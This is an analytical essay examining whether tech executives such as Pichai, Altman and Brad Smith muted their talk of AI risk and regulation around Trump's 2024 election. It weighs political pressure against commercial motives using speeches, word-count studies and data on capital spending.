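Google's chief executive has left a longer series of statements, and one of them dates from about six weeks before the election.

In January 2020 the Financial Times published Pichai's essay *Why Google thinks we need to regulate AI* (2020), under a line saying that companies cannot just "let market forces decide how it will be used". Pichai wrote that AI "needs to be regulated" and that "It is too important not to." According to RTInsights' *Google CEO*, he thought Europe's data protection law could be a strong foundation and that new areas such as self-driving cars would need new rules. Five years later, three months after the election, he told the Paris summit that "The biggest risk could be missing out." Taken alone, these two texts suggest that Pichai changed his mind completely.

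But the 2020 essay was milder than its title. TNW's *Sundar Pichai offers a cryptic warning against over-regulating AI* (2020) called it a "preemptive strike" against strict rules. The same day, Pichai was in Brussels asking for a "proportionate approach", in the words of *Google owner calls for 'proportionate approach' to AI regulation* (2020), a Reuters report carried by Lincoln Daily News. The European Commission was drafting AI rules, and earlier that month the Trump administration had urged Europe not to regulate aggressively. Pichai's best-known call for regulation thus came during Trump's first term and went somewhat against the administration's advice.

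Pichai kept up the theme through the first half of 2023. In March, when thousands signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, he backed regulation but not the pause (Fortune, 2023). In April he told 60 Minutes that there "seems to be a mismatch" between the speed of the technology and the speed at which institutions adapt (quoted in UTS's *Look! It writes bad poetry!*, 2023). In May he wrote in the Financial Times that AI was "too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well". Fortune (2023) paired this with a blog post from the same day in which Altman wrote that "we have to manage risk" from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

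By September 2024 the emphasis had moved to opportunity. Pichai's speech to the United Nations, *UN Summit of the Future*, was mainly about how AI could help with translation, science, disaster warnings and growth. He asked for "smart product regulation that mitigates harms" and resists protectionism. The danger he discussed most was that poor countries might be left without AI. Biden was still president, and the November election had not yet taken place.

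The Paris speech of February 10, 2025, which Google posted as *The AI Action Summit* (2025), reuses much of this material, including the list of risks. In New York, Pichai had named problems with "accuracy, factuality, and bias", then misuse such as deepfakes, then the effect on work. In Paris he again named accuracy, factuality, deepfakes and the effect on work, and added energy use and unequal access. Neither speech uses the word "safety" about AI or mentions catastrophic risk. On regulation he went further than in New York, asking governments to rely on existing laws and fill gaps rather than write "entirely new laws wholesale". He also said Google was excited about the path that Trump and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, were taking on infrastructure.

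In Paris, Pichai dropped "bias" from the list of AI's faults. He also changed "we have the chance to be inclusive from the start", which he had told the UN, to "we have the chance to democratize access from the start", and left the rest of the passage almost word for word the same. Trump had spent the previous three weeks dismantling diversity programs, and a speechwriter who wanted to avoid annoying the White House would probably have changed exactly those words. But speechwriters also change words for no reason, so the two edits are only weak evidence of political caution.

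### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft's usual spokesman on policy is its president, Brad Smith, rather than Nadella. In May 2023 Smith published a blueprint that called for licenses for the most capable models and safety brakes on AI that controls critical infrastructure. By January 2024, still before the election, he was already presenting responsibility and growth together. He spoke at a business event about how responsible development could "improve lives and drive innovation", according to the summary by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024).

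On January 3, 2025, two months after the election, Smith set out his hopes for the next four years in Microsoft's *The golden opportunity for American AI* (2025). He compared AI to electricity and praised an executive order on AI that Trump had signed in 2019. He wrote that the country "cannot afford to slow its own private sector with heavy-handed regulations". He acknowledged that AI would displace some jobs, but said almost nothing about other dangers. He also indirectly praised the Biden administration by crediting "the past four years" with useful international cooperation on AI.

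In his written testimony for the hearing with Altman, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Smith was warmer still. He welcomed three of Trump's recent executive orders by name, on permitting, skilled trades and AI education, and again recalled the one from 2019. When Cruz asked about prior approval, Smith agreed with Altman and warned against "pre-approval requirements, including at state levels". Like Altman, he had reversed his position, having proposed licensing two years earlier. He still said yes to NIST standards and to labels on AI-generated images, video and audio. Microsoft therefore still wanted some rules in 2025, but no longer the kind that would let a government stop a release.

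Zuckerberg is an exception to the pattern. He had never proposed licensing, so he had no such proposal to withdraw, and in public he took the danger slightly more seriously in 2025 than he had a year before, even though he was doing more than most to stay on good terms with Trump. In July 2024, before the election, he published a long defense of open-source AI, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. He discussed both accidental and deliberate harm, referred to the most catastrophic scenarios as science fiction, and argued that open models would be safer because more people could inspect them. In July 2025, a week after Trump's Action Plan came out, he published a letter about "personal superintelligence". He wrote that the technology would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open, though this was one short passage in an optimistic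 letter.

### Fourteen texts scored sentence by sentence

Pairs of quotations are easy to cherry-pick. Héctor Pérez-Urbina of the University of Cambridge used a scoring system to try to avoid this in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025). The "doctrine" is his name for excessive trust in technology as the best answer to social problems. He divides it into four parts: seeing social problems as technical ones, preferring single quick fixes, thinking technology superior to other approaches, and having an almost religious faith in its power.

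He first listed 19 people with power over how companies fund and build AI: 11 chief executives, three chief technology officers and five managing partners of venture capital firms. The list includes Pichai, Nadella, Jassy, Huang, Zuckerberg, Altman, Amodei and Musk, but not Apple's Cook. In March 2025 he searched for op-eds, blog posts and book chapters of at least 750 words that these people had published since 2017, and found 32. He kept the authors who had written the most, on the most separate dates, and took two texts from each, which left 14 texts by seven authors.

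Pérez-Urbina then labeled individual sentences. Twelve codes mark expressions of the doctrine, and each has an opposite for sentences that contradict it. Ten more codes mark how an author responds to a worry about AI, such as admitting a risk, dismissing it, or proposing a remedy. His sample sentence, "Technology will usher in an era of prosperity for all mankind", gets two codes, one for treating technology as the engine of progress and one for promising a utopia.

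To turn labels into a score, he divides the count for each code by the length of the text, so that it becomes a rate per thousand words, and multiplies by a weight of 1 or 2. Codes for the doctrine's central beliefs, or for especially forceful responses, get a 2. He adds everything that favors the doctrine into one total and everything against it into another:

- adherence = pro total − anti total
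- balance = the smaller total ÷ the sum of both totals

His worked example is a text of 2,000 words. Six sentences call technology the engine of progress (weight 2), which is 3 per thousand words and adds 6 points. Four sentences overvalue efficiency (weight 1), which is 2 per thousand and adds 2 points. If the author's responses to worries add another 2 points in the doctrine's favor, the total is 10. If sentences on the other side come to 5, adherence is 10 − 5 = 5, so the text leans toward the doctrine. Balance is 5 ÷ 15, or about 0.33, on a scale from 0 (entirely one-sided) to 0.5 (evenly split).

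Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one, and four of those five also became more one-sided. The dates matter more here than the scores:

| Author | Earlier text | Later text | Adherence in later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2024 | Higher |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | November 2023 | October 2024 | Higher |
| Marc Andreessen (investor) | June 2023 | October 2023 | Higher |
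| Vinod Khosla (investor) | September 2017 | September 2024 | Higher |
| Sundar Pichai (Google) | January 2020 | February 2025 | Higher |
| Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft AI) | September 2023 | January 2024 | Lower |
| Hemant Taneja (investor) | March 2018 | January 2022 | Not higher |

Of the 14 texts, only Pichai's Paris speech dates from after the election. The other four increases happened before it, and three of the four texts with the highest scores date from 2023 or 2024. Pérez-Urbina writes that Trump's victory "marked a pivotal moment" for the way people discuss AI in the United States. He may be right, but one text from after the election is too little evidence to show it. His other suggested causes, including rapid technical progress, the surge in investment and a backlash against the safety debate of early 2023, at least fall within the period his texts cover.

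Even with better dates, scores from only seven authors would be weak evidence of a change. If each author's second text were equally likely to score higher or lower than the first, there would be about a 23 percent chance that five or more of the seven scored higher. Pérez-Urbina reports no check by a second coder. Of the six heads of big-tech companies, only Pichai is in the final sample. Suleyman now runs Microsoft's AI division, but he wrote both of his texts before he joined the company.

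The difference in audience is a more serious problem. Amodei's first text is a set of remarks to the British safety summit about his company's safety policy, and his second is a long essay about how well things could go. He was bound to sound more hopeful in the essay, but he kept warning about AI throughout 2025. Pérez-Urbina cautions that two texts by one author may differ because of purpose, readership or venue, even if the author's convictions haven't changed. His selection rule made this problem worse. Where he had a choice, he preferred two different kinds of text from the same author, such as a blog post and an op-ed, which helps in studying a person's range but makes it harder to study change over time.

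The adherence score also combines acknowledgment of risk with the choice of remedy, which need separating here. Admitting a risk counts 1 against the doctrine, and proposing a remedy outside technology, such as a law, counts 2 against it. Proposing a technical remedy counts 2 in its favor. An author who names a danger and recommends research into safer models therefore gains a point overall for trust in technology, while one who stops asking for legislation scores higher without saying anything new about danger. Pérez-Urbina's close reading is more informative. Thirteen of the 14 texts acknowledge some risk, and all 13 then manage, justify or resolve it in technology's favor. Only Andreessen's manifesto of October 2023 acknowledges none. These authors were already offering reassurance long before the election. The study quotes Pichai addressing risk both in 2020, in a sentence about rules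 that consider "safety, explainability, fairness and accountability", and in 2025, in one about policy that addresses risks "without stymying innovation".

### Word counts from OpenAI's website

A larger body of text exists for one company. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, collected 424 articles that OpenAI had published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025, and counted key terms year by year after grouping variants such as "safe", "safely" and "safety". These are some of their results:

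| Term | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe, safety | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| risk | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| policy | 20 | 92 | 122 | 57 |
| responsible | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 |
| alignment | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| governance | 0 | 33 | 18 | 5 |
| ethics | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

OpenAI wrote about safety and risk far more in 2024 than in 2023, so there was no general retreat from either word before the election. The trend after the election is less clear. At its pace in the first seven months of 2025, the company would have used "safe" and its variants about 550 times that year and "risk" about 340 times, which is below 2024 but well above 2023. These raw totals don't account for the number or length of articles OpenAI published, and a single technical report about a new model can contain dozens of mentions.

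For every 100 uses of "safe" or "safety", OpenAI used "risk" 53 times in 2023, 56 times in 2024 and 62 times in 2025. Its use of "governance" fell from about nine to fewer than three, then to fewer than two. The counts for "governance" are small, and a post or two about governing superintelligence in 2023 could account for many of that year's 33 uses. Still, the figures are consistent with what Altman did in the Senate. The company kept discussing risk but talked less about who should govern the technology, and most of that decline came by 2024.

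Word counts can mislead in other ways. "Policy" peaked at 143 mentions in 2017, when OpenAI's researchers used it as a technical term for the rule a trained program uses to choose its actions. The use of "safety" has also changed. Wilfley and colleagues found it in phrases about risk and company committees in 2023 and 2024, and in phrases like "safety check" and "safety testing" by mid-2025. They complain that OpenAI uses safety as a substitute for ethics, a word that appears in only 16 of the 424 articles. If OpenAI did make that substitution, it was well under way before Trump's return.

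On the website, OpenAI used "safe" and its variants about 46 times a month in the first seven months of 2025. Altman, its chief executive, used the word once in his written statement to Cruz's committee. The company was plainly still willing to use the word, but Altman (or whoever drafted the statement) judged that it did not suit the committee.

### "Security" and other replacement words

Some executives had been using the word "security" for years before June 2025, when the government renamed its AI Safety Institute and "security" began to look like the approved word for what people used to call safety. In 2023, when Biden was president and "safety" was in fashion, Google's *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress* listed opportunity, responsibility and security as its three pillars. Under security, it included both sharing information about vulnerabilities and how to "align sophisticated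 and complex AI with human values", which most researchers would call a safety problem.

The institute changed more than its name, because its list of threats no longer included loss of human control over AI. Smith's January 2025 essay moves further from the original meaning of safety. He asks for "strong security protection for AI components in trusted datacenters", by which he means keeping American chips and models out of the wrong hands. That is a reasonable worry, but it concerns who owns the technology, and addressing it would not reassure anyone who fears what the technology might do in its owner's hands. He also presents cybersecurity, privacy and "digital safety" as selling points to persuade foreign customers to choose American products over Chinese ones.

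Altman changed his language in a similar way with the phrase "democratic AI". In his 2025 statement, the great danger is that an authoritarian version of the technology will prevail over an American one. The stakes he describes are as high as in 2023, but his argument now gives the government a reason to build faster rather than set up a licensing agency. Counting alarming sentences would miss this change, since Altman still sounds alarmed.

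### The gap between 2023 and 2025

Altman and Smith made the sharpest reversals, on licensing, and the timing of those reversals is the hardest to establish. Both men supported licenses in 2023 and opposed prior approval in May 2025, and the election fell between those dates.

Altman had worked out most of the optimistic and patriotic parts of his May 2025 Senate testimony before Trump won. In July 2024 he published an op-ed in the Washington Post about whether democratic or authoritarian countries would control AI. That September he published the essay that Pérez-Urbina scored as extremely favorable to technology, in which he wrote that in future "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now". His Senate statement contains nearly the same sentence and the same contrast between democratic and authoritarian AI. The op-ed came out in the same month as the Republican platform, so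 he may already have had a Trump presidency in mind, though an argument about beating China would have appealed to either party.

The wider group's reluctance began earlier. Only one of Pérez-Urbina's 19 executives and investors signed the March 2023 open letter in favor of a pause. In May 2024, 16 leading AI companies made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, but the governments there had already added innovation to the agenda. By that September, Pichai's language had visibly shifted toward opportunity.

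The election is a more plausible explanation in Smith's case. He warned about "heavy-handed regulations" 17 days before the inauguration, in an essay addressed to the new administration. The open praise for Trump's orders came later, as did the testimony in which he and Altman told a Republican chairman that prior approval would do harm. Smith's distaste for regulation had limits, and by July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he was complaining that the government "doesn't have the tools it needs" to deal with dangerous models.

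## The case that executives muted themselves to suit the administration

In May 2025 Altman and Smith each warned a Republican committee against the kind of government approval they had asked for in 2023. An obvious explanation is that they were telling powerful people what those people wanted to hear. Public Citizen interprets most of the industry's behavior since the election this way, as "deliberate campaigns to ingratiate themselves with the Trump administration". Its paper is mainly about money, contracts and immigration, though, and the argument about AI risk needs more steps. In its strongest form it has four premises:

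1. The government could reward or punish these companies.
2. It had made plain that it disliked talk of AI safety.
3. The executives' language moved its way.
4. The language would not have moved so far under another president.

There is good evidence for the government's power and for its dislikes. The comparison with another president is much harder to establish.

### The power to reward and punish

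All six big-tech companies had antitrust cases, tariffs, export rules or other federal business to worry about. That gives executives a reason to watch their words only if officials treat friends and critics differently. The best evidence that they do comes from Trump's first term. In 2018 his administration began putting tariffs on Chinese goods and let importers apply for exemptions for individual products. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared 7,015 applications with the applicants' lobbying and political donations. It used donations from the 2016 election cycle, well before the tariffs, so that companies could not have made them to win an exemption.

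The government approved 14.6 percent of the applications. A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's donations to Republicans raised its chance of approval by 3.94 percentage points, and the same increase for Democrats lowered it by 3.40 points. Each effect is about a quarter of the average approval rate. Getting meetings and explaining their case would not explain why companies did worse when they gave to Democrats, though it might explain why they did better when they gave to Republicans. An approval was worth about $51 million in market value to the median company.

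Applications that met the official criteria also did better, so politics did not decide everything. Fotak and colleagues found no effect of donations in a separate program for steel and aluminum tariffs, which the Commerce Department ran with oversight from an inspector general. Favoritism seems to have depended on how much freedom officials had. If so, an executive should worry more about an export license or an antitrust settlement than about a case already before a judge.

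These results concern donations rather than speech. But in May 2025, after Walmart's chief executive, Doug McMillon, told investors that the company could not "absorb all the pressure" from tariffs, Trump told Walmart on social media to stop blaming tariffs for its prices. *Disclosing to Politicians* (Gallemore, Hoopes and colleagues, 2025) recounts this episode alongside Amazon's abandoned plan to show customers the cost of tariffs. Quartz reported that the White House also kept a loyalty report card on 553 companies.

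Every recent president has had power over large companies, and several have attacked them in public. Bill Clinton criticized drug makers, and Biden criticized retailers over prices. Yet executives complained freely under Obama. Fareed Zakaria's *Why CEOs are silent in the face of Trump's destruction* describes the heads of Verizon and Cisco complaining about the uncertainty his government was causing. Defenders of the political alignment explanation can reply that executives expect Trump, unlike Obama, to use his power against a particular company over a particular remark. The Walmart and Amazon episodes support that reply, but neither was about AI. The clearest AI case is Anthropic's lawsuit alleging that the Pentagon punished the company for its public views on safety (Calvert (2026), in *Will the First Amendment Affect the Midterms?*). That dispute dates from 2026, so it cannot explain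 what Altman and Smith told the Senate in 2025.

### The signal and the response

Other officials were blunter than Vance had been in Paris or Lutnick in his statement. Sacks talked about a "doomer industrial complex" and a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, complained that international efforts to govern AI kept up "a general atmosphere of fear". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, collects these remarks. It also cites a report that officials pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop bills imposing safety and transparency requirements on AI companies. Like Vance's point about incumbents, the charge of regulatory capture (bending regulation to one's own benefit) made any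 warning from a company head look self-serving.

The administration's signal was narrower than these remarks suggest, however, because its Action Plan identified biological weapons and hacking as risks. The usual reply is that a cautious company will avoid the whole subject rather than work out which risks it can safely mention. That is plausible, but it implies that executives also said less about biological weapons and hacking, and the available word counts can't test this because they don't separate one danger from another.

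The executives' language mostly moved toward the government's position, although Zuckerberg, who courted Trump harder than most, did not fit the pattern. Timing is a bigger problem for this explanation, because much of the shift toward optimism came before the election. Executives could have changed their language in anticipation of a Trump win, which would help explain changes in 2024 but not earlier ones. Public Citizen reports that executives from Amazon, Apple and Google were contacting Trump as election day approached, and that Bezos held back the Washington Post's planned endorsement of Kamala Harris in late October. Trump boasted that Pichai had phoned to praise his campaign appearance at a McDonald's.

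### Another president, or the same one in 2017

Nobody can observe how executives would have talked under President Harris, but their responses to Trump can be compared across his two terms. In 2017, Cook, Pichai, Zuckerberg and Musk all criticized Trump's decision to leave the Paris climate agreement, and Musk quit the president's business councils over it. When Trump began the withdrawal again on his first day back in office in 2025, these executives "said nothing", according to Public Citizen.

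The president and the policy were the same, so something about the companies or their situation must have changed. Fear may explain it, but by then the companies also needed enormous amounts of electricity for data centers, as they would have under Harris. Public Citizen itself says this need made dropping their climate principles "politically convenient".

Corporate speech as a whole did not follow Trump during his first term. *Partisan Corporate Speech* (Cassidy and Kempf, 2025) draws on about 4.4 million tweets from large American companies in the S&P 500. It searches the companies' tweets from 2012 to 2022 for phrases typical of Democratic or Republican members of Congress. Before 2017, less than 0.5 percent of the tweets sounded partisan, about evenly split between the parties. The share more than doubled in late 2017. From early 2019, Democratic-sounding tweets rose sharply, mostly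 about diversity, climate and commemorations such as Pride Month, while Republican-sounding ones stayed roughly flat.

With Trump in the White House, large companies sounded more like his opponents. Cassidy and Kempf attribute part of this to investors. Companies in which the asset manager BlackRock held a large stake used more Democratic language after BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, urged corporate leaders in 2019 to engage with divisive social issues. If investors influence corporate speech more than presidents do, executives may have toned down their talk of AI risk to suit shareholders who wanted growth.

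Supporters of the alignment explanation can reply that the second term is different. In *Corporations as Political and Governing Actors in the Current Era*, the law professor Gatti (2026) argues that pressure and retaliation have become open. He thinks corporate engagement always depended on incentives and risk, and he regards today's silence as a predictable response to greater political risk rather than as hypocrisy. This reply keeps the explanation viable but makes it a claim about how Trump governs in his second term, so it needs evidence from that term.

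The federal government's attitude was also shifting before Trump returned. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, saw early signs late in Biden's term that the government would act chiefly as an enabler of AI companies, and points to an October 2024 speech by his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. Executives would probably have talked a good deal about data centers and competition with China under a Harris administration too. But Smith would not have praised Trump's executive orders, and Pichai might have kept the word "bias" in his speech. No one knows whether Altman would still have abandoned licensing.

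### Seeking favors

Even if all four premises hold, they don't establish how politics changed what executives said. A company may add praise to win favors, leave things out because it is afraid, or have a careful public affairs office put the same message into words that officials like. People who say the industry "caved" tend not to distinguish between these responses, though each leaves different evidence.

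Gallemore and colleagues provide the best measurement of favor-seeking. They examined earnings calls, in which executives present quarterly results and take questions from analysts. Their sample was 7,843 calls from Trump's two terms in which 2,109 companies discussed tariffs. A language model scored the tariff discussion in each call for "political tailoring", from 1 (none) to 5 (strong and pervasive). About half of the calls scored 1 or 2, and around 15 percent scored 4 or 5. The share of high scores was 2.4 percentage points larger in the second term than in the first.

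Companies tailored their language more if they were more exposed to imports, lobbied on trade, donated through political action committees or had Republican-leaning chief executives. In the first term, companies that had tailored their language more were also more likely to win tariff exemptions, even after the researchers accounted for donations and lobbying. They found no such link with government contracts. They caution that the flattering talk may not have caused the exemptions, since a company that praises tariffs on an earnings call is probably making the same case elsewhere.

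The score also doesn't reliably separate flattery from agreement. One of the strongest examples of tailoring comes from Cleveland-Cliffs, a steelmaker that benefits from tariffs on foreign steel, so its executives may have been sincere. An AI executive who praises deregulation is similarly hard to interpret, because his company wants deregulation anyway. The score is also only moderately reliable. When the researchers ran the model again, its two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.95, but the correlation with a larger model's scores was 0.68.

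Differences between companies accounted for most of the variation in the tariff study, and changes over time for less than 2 percent. If talk about AI follows the same pattern, the effect should appear in particular companies with particular requests rather than across the industry.

AI companies wanted things from the administration. In December 2024, a technology communications executive said in Axios' *Tech employees go silent as CEOs donate to Trump's inaugural fund* that employees understood the stakes, and that "you have to engage with Trump directly if you want to get things done". Several of the companies wanted a federal override of state AI laws. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Will Supercharge Work—for Lobbyists* reported that when the White House proposed one, critics of the industry called it a favor to companies that had donated to Trump's projects. But the administration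 had its own reasons to oppose state regulation, and would likely have opposed it without the donations.

### Fearing retaliation

Fear among executives is hard to study because frightened people say little on the record. At a meeting in March 2025, Yale's Jeffrey Sonnenfeld had dozens of top executives polled on how far the stock market would have to fall before chief executives should collectively voice concerns about Trump. *CEOs had said they'd speak out against Trump if stocks sink 20%* (Ma, 2025) reports that 44 percent said a fall of 20 percent, 22 percent said 30 percent, and 10 percent said 50 percent. The other 24 percent thought speaking out was not their role. By early April the Nasdaq had dropped more than 20 percent from its high of the past year, and the executives were still quiet in public. The question had not specified a starting point for the fall, so it is unclear exactly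 when they should have spoken out by their own standard.

Some of the same executives had reportedly complained about tariffs to Trump and his staff in private. "They don't want to be the lightning rod," Sonnenfeld said. Fear, unlike sincere agreement with the president, would produce this kind of gap between private and public speech. An AI equivalent would be an executive who warned officials in private while reassuring the public. Reports of this would greatly strengthen the case, but they are hard to find.

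Silence is also normal corporate behavior. Carmel, a business professor, analyzed about 200 leading American chief executives in 2018 and found that most were publicly neutral about Trump and only a handful strongly opposed him. The evidence suggested that fear of retaliation was one reason. But *What would it take for the titans of corporate America to rise*, published in The Conversation, notes that political neutrality had been a corporate norm for decades.

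In January 2026, after federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, the former Medtronic chief Bill George told Fortune (2026) that the executives he knew were "very afraid of being attacked, of retribution". In the same article, the political scientist Matthew Levendusky gave a more ordinary reason for corporate silence. He said that taking sides angers some employees, shareholders or directors, so companies do best to say little unless an issue is central to their interests. AI is central to the big-tech companies' interests, so this reason explains less in their case, which leaves more room for fear or commercial calculation as explanations.

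The most careful study of people hiding their views in 2025 is about economists. That February, US agencies, including the National Science Foundation (NSF), began enforcing lists of unwelcome words, such as "diversity" and "climate change", in grant applications. In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) examined 14,412 working papers published by two research networks from January 2020 to December 2025. Economists circulate working papers before journals review them, so changes in wording appear within months and reflect the economists' own choices.

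The researchers compared papers from American universities that depend heavily on NSF money with papers from those that depend on it less. They used a language model to read the listed words in context, so that "equity" in the sense of shares would not count as a sensitive use. After the lists appeared, the chance that an abstract used a listed word in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 7.5 percentage points at the NSF-dependent universities, relative to the others. This is a large drop, because at most about 15 percent of abstracts in the whole sample used the words that way. Papers with direct NSF funding did not account for it. The government had no control over any of these papers, and the researchers conclude that economists were censoring themselves to protect future grants. They liken these economists to Václav Havel's greengrocer, who puts a communist slogan in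 his shop window only to avoid trouble.

This is good evidence that educated Americans with secure jobs changed their public wording in 2025 because of what the government might do later. But the economists had a list and a known penalty, whereas AI executives had to interpret speeches. Executives also have lawyers, lobbyists and something the president wants. Six companies are also far too few for a method that compares more exposed people with less exposed ones.

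### Choosing words for officials

In early 2025 the White House asked for advice on its AI policy, and technology companies responded with arguments about beating China. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump's call for AI deregulation gets strong backing from Big Tech* says they pressed for looser rules as the only way to keep America's lead. OpenAI went furthest, according to Space Daily, asking for protection from autocratic powers and from "layers of laws and bureaucracy". The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI wanted Washington not to regulate AI and to stop the states from regulating it.

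A policy submission is weak evidence of what a company's executives privately think. Lobbyists write for the officials who will read the document, whoever is president, and executives who feared AI in 2023 could still fear it while their company wrote about China. The gap between Altman's Senate statement and OpenAI's website in 2025 suggests that something similar happened there.

Altman's remarks about Trump show how criticism can survive alongside praise. In 2016 he called Trump "erratic, abusive". In January 2026, after the Minneapolis killing, he told his staff that the immigration authorities had gone "too far", but also that Trump was "a very strong leader" who he hoped would "rise to this moment". The Irish Times' *Trump and CEOs* (2026) dismisses most such statements that month as hedged and free of consequences. That seems a little harsh, because the compliment doesn't hide the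 criticism. If executives hedged their warnings about AI risk in the same way, a count of only the outright warnings would overstate how much they had muted themselves.

### Diversity and content moderation

The same companies changed their position on other subjects around January 2025, and researchers have measured the retreat from diversity language much better than the change in AI talk. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Evolving DEI Disclosure Practices in SEC Filings* (2025) reports that 90 percent of S&P 500 companies used "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) or similar language in their 2024 annual reports to the securities regulator, but only 34 percent did in their most recent reports as of June 2025. The Institute for Sustainable Finance used a broader measure and found a smaller drop. The average number of diversity keywords in the filings of 1,500 companies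 fell by nearly 25 percent between 2024 and 2025, in Republican and Democratic states alike and most of all at larger companies. Technology companies led the retreat, with 78 percent toning down their references to diversity, according to a study by the Conference Board, a business research group, cited in MediaPost's *The Rising Risks Of DEI Gone Dark*.

Amazon circulated an internal memo about rolling back diversity programs before the inauguration. It later cut mentions of inclusion and diversity from its annual report and removed the word "transgender" from its web page on the subject, according to Public Citizen. *The Tech DEI Backlash* (2025), a review of software companies, lists a report that Google had ended its diversity hiring goals.

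Zuckerberg announced in January 2025 that Meta would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States. *Censorship-by-Proxy*, a white paper from the law and economics think tank ICLE, argues that Trump took office promising to end government censorship, then used two federal agencies to pressure platforms, advertisers and fact-checkers. Meta made its change before any of that pressure could begin, so if Zuckerberg was accommodating Trump, he did so in advance. He might also have been glad to drop an expensive program that annoyed many of his users.

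The changes to diversity programs show that these companies were able and willing to rewrite their public positions within weeks of a change of government. They are limited evidence about AI, though, because diversity programs carried a legal danger that talk about AI risk never did. Under an executive order Trump signed in January 2025, federal contractors had to certify that they ran no unlawful diversity programs. A false certification could expose a company to triple damages, the loss of its contracts and criminal penalties. *DEI in Transition* (Tonello, 2025) calls companies' new wording on diversity a "legal- and risk-driven reframing".

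Some of the retreat on diversity also started earlier. Among the 100 largest companies, the share that tied executives' pay to diversity goals fell from 83 percent in 2023 to 45 percent in 2025, the third straight annual decline, according to Governance Intelligence. The fall in diversity language is harder to date because the Conference Board's *DEI in Transition* (2025) counts terms in the first half of each year, which can't show whether companies began deleting them before or after November 2024.

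Companies continued much of their diversity work under new wording. ESG Dive reports that 79 percent of S&P 500 companies disclosed that a board committee oversaw diversity, up from 72 percent a year earlier, even as their use of "DEI" fell by 68 percent. This suggests that companies under political pressure give up words before they give up the practices those words describe, which makes a similar pattern at the AI companies more plausible but does not prove that it occurred.

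### What the explanation predicts

If executives muted themselves to suit the administration, warnings about AI should have become rarest at the companies with the most at stake in its decisions. Gatti expects a similar pattern, in which some companies retreat, others carry on quietly, and those with less to lose keep speaking openly.

The research on tariffs helps to define "most to lose". Gallemore and colleagues found that companies with the federal government as a major customer tailored their language less than others, perhaps because they already had their contracts. The companies with most to lose therefore seem to be those that depend on pending decisions left to officials' discretion. Nvidia's export licenses and Apple's tariff exemptions fit that description better than the cloud contracts that Amazon and Microsoft had already signed. The test also has to measure change in what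 executives say, since an executive who never warned of catastrophe can't have stopped doing so. Where a company's political and commercial interests coincide, as Nvidia's do, silence supports both explanations equally.

The explanation also predicts that warnings should return when the government's attitude softens, as it did in 2026. Anthropic's model Mythos was so good at finding ways to break into software that officials considered it a national security risk. According to Platformer, the White House began discussing government review of new models before release, an idea its own officials had mocked. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic normally got the government's go-ahead before a wide release, which Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) says would have been unthinkable a few months earlier.

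That same month, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in the previous five weeks Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had each published a detailed case for regulating frontier models. The government moved first and the executives followed, which is the order the political alignment explanation requires. The explanation fits Altman particularly well, because a year earlier he had said that prior approval would be disastrous.

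Other things had also changed, which weakens the test. The models had become more dangerous, which would give a sincere executive reason to speak up. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute thinks public fear had made it untenable for company heads to oppose all regulation, so they tried to get into "the driver's seat". They also had a practical motive, because the government was now delaying products without clear rules for doing so. In June, Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described companies having to navigate personalities as much as policy, and The Next Web (2026) reported that the industry was preparing a joint push for a written framework.

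These explanations would be easier to tell apart if the president became hostile to AI warnings again while the models stayed as dangerous and the public as worried. Executives who had been following his lead should then stop giving such warnings, starting with those who needed the most from him.

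## The case that commercial motives or settled convictions explain the change

Much of the turn toward optimism came before Trump won, so some of its causes must have been at work under Biden. The obvious candidate is commercial interest. As companies invested more in AI, talking about its dangers could do more harm to their business, and asking for regulation became less appealing once legislators began to draft it. It is also possible that most big-tech executives never believed the darker warnings and so had few fears to stop voicing. Under either explanation, they would have sounded much the same in 2025 if Harris had been president.

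### Spending on data centers

Four companies, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, do most of the building. This is their combined capital spending, meaning money spent on long-lived assets, in this case mostly data centers and the servers inside them:

| Year | Capital spending | Growth over previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $155 billion | |
| 2024 | $251 billion | 62% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | 66% |
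| 2026 (forecast) | $720–740 billion | 73–78% |

The 2023 figure comes from *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) on Platformonomics, a long-running blog by the investor Charles Fitzgerald, and the next two come from the blog's *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. For 2026, Fitzgerald added up the forecasts that the companies had given investors by late October (*Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). In February, their plans had come to a little over $630 billion, according to Angelo (2026). The totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as nearly $40 billion in 2025 for Amazon's retail business.

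Growth barely changed around the election. Epoch AI, a research group, added Oracle to the four companies and fitted a curve to figures from their securities filings. It found growth of about 72 percent a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025. The boom was therefore about a year and a half old when Trump won, and any effect it had on executives' language should have started under Biden.

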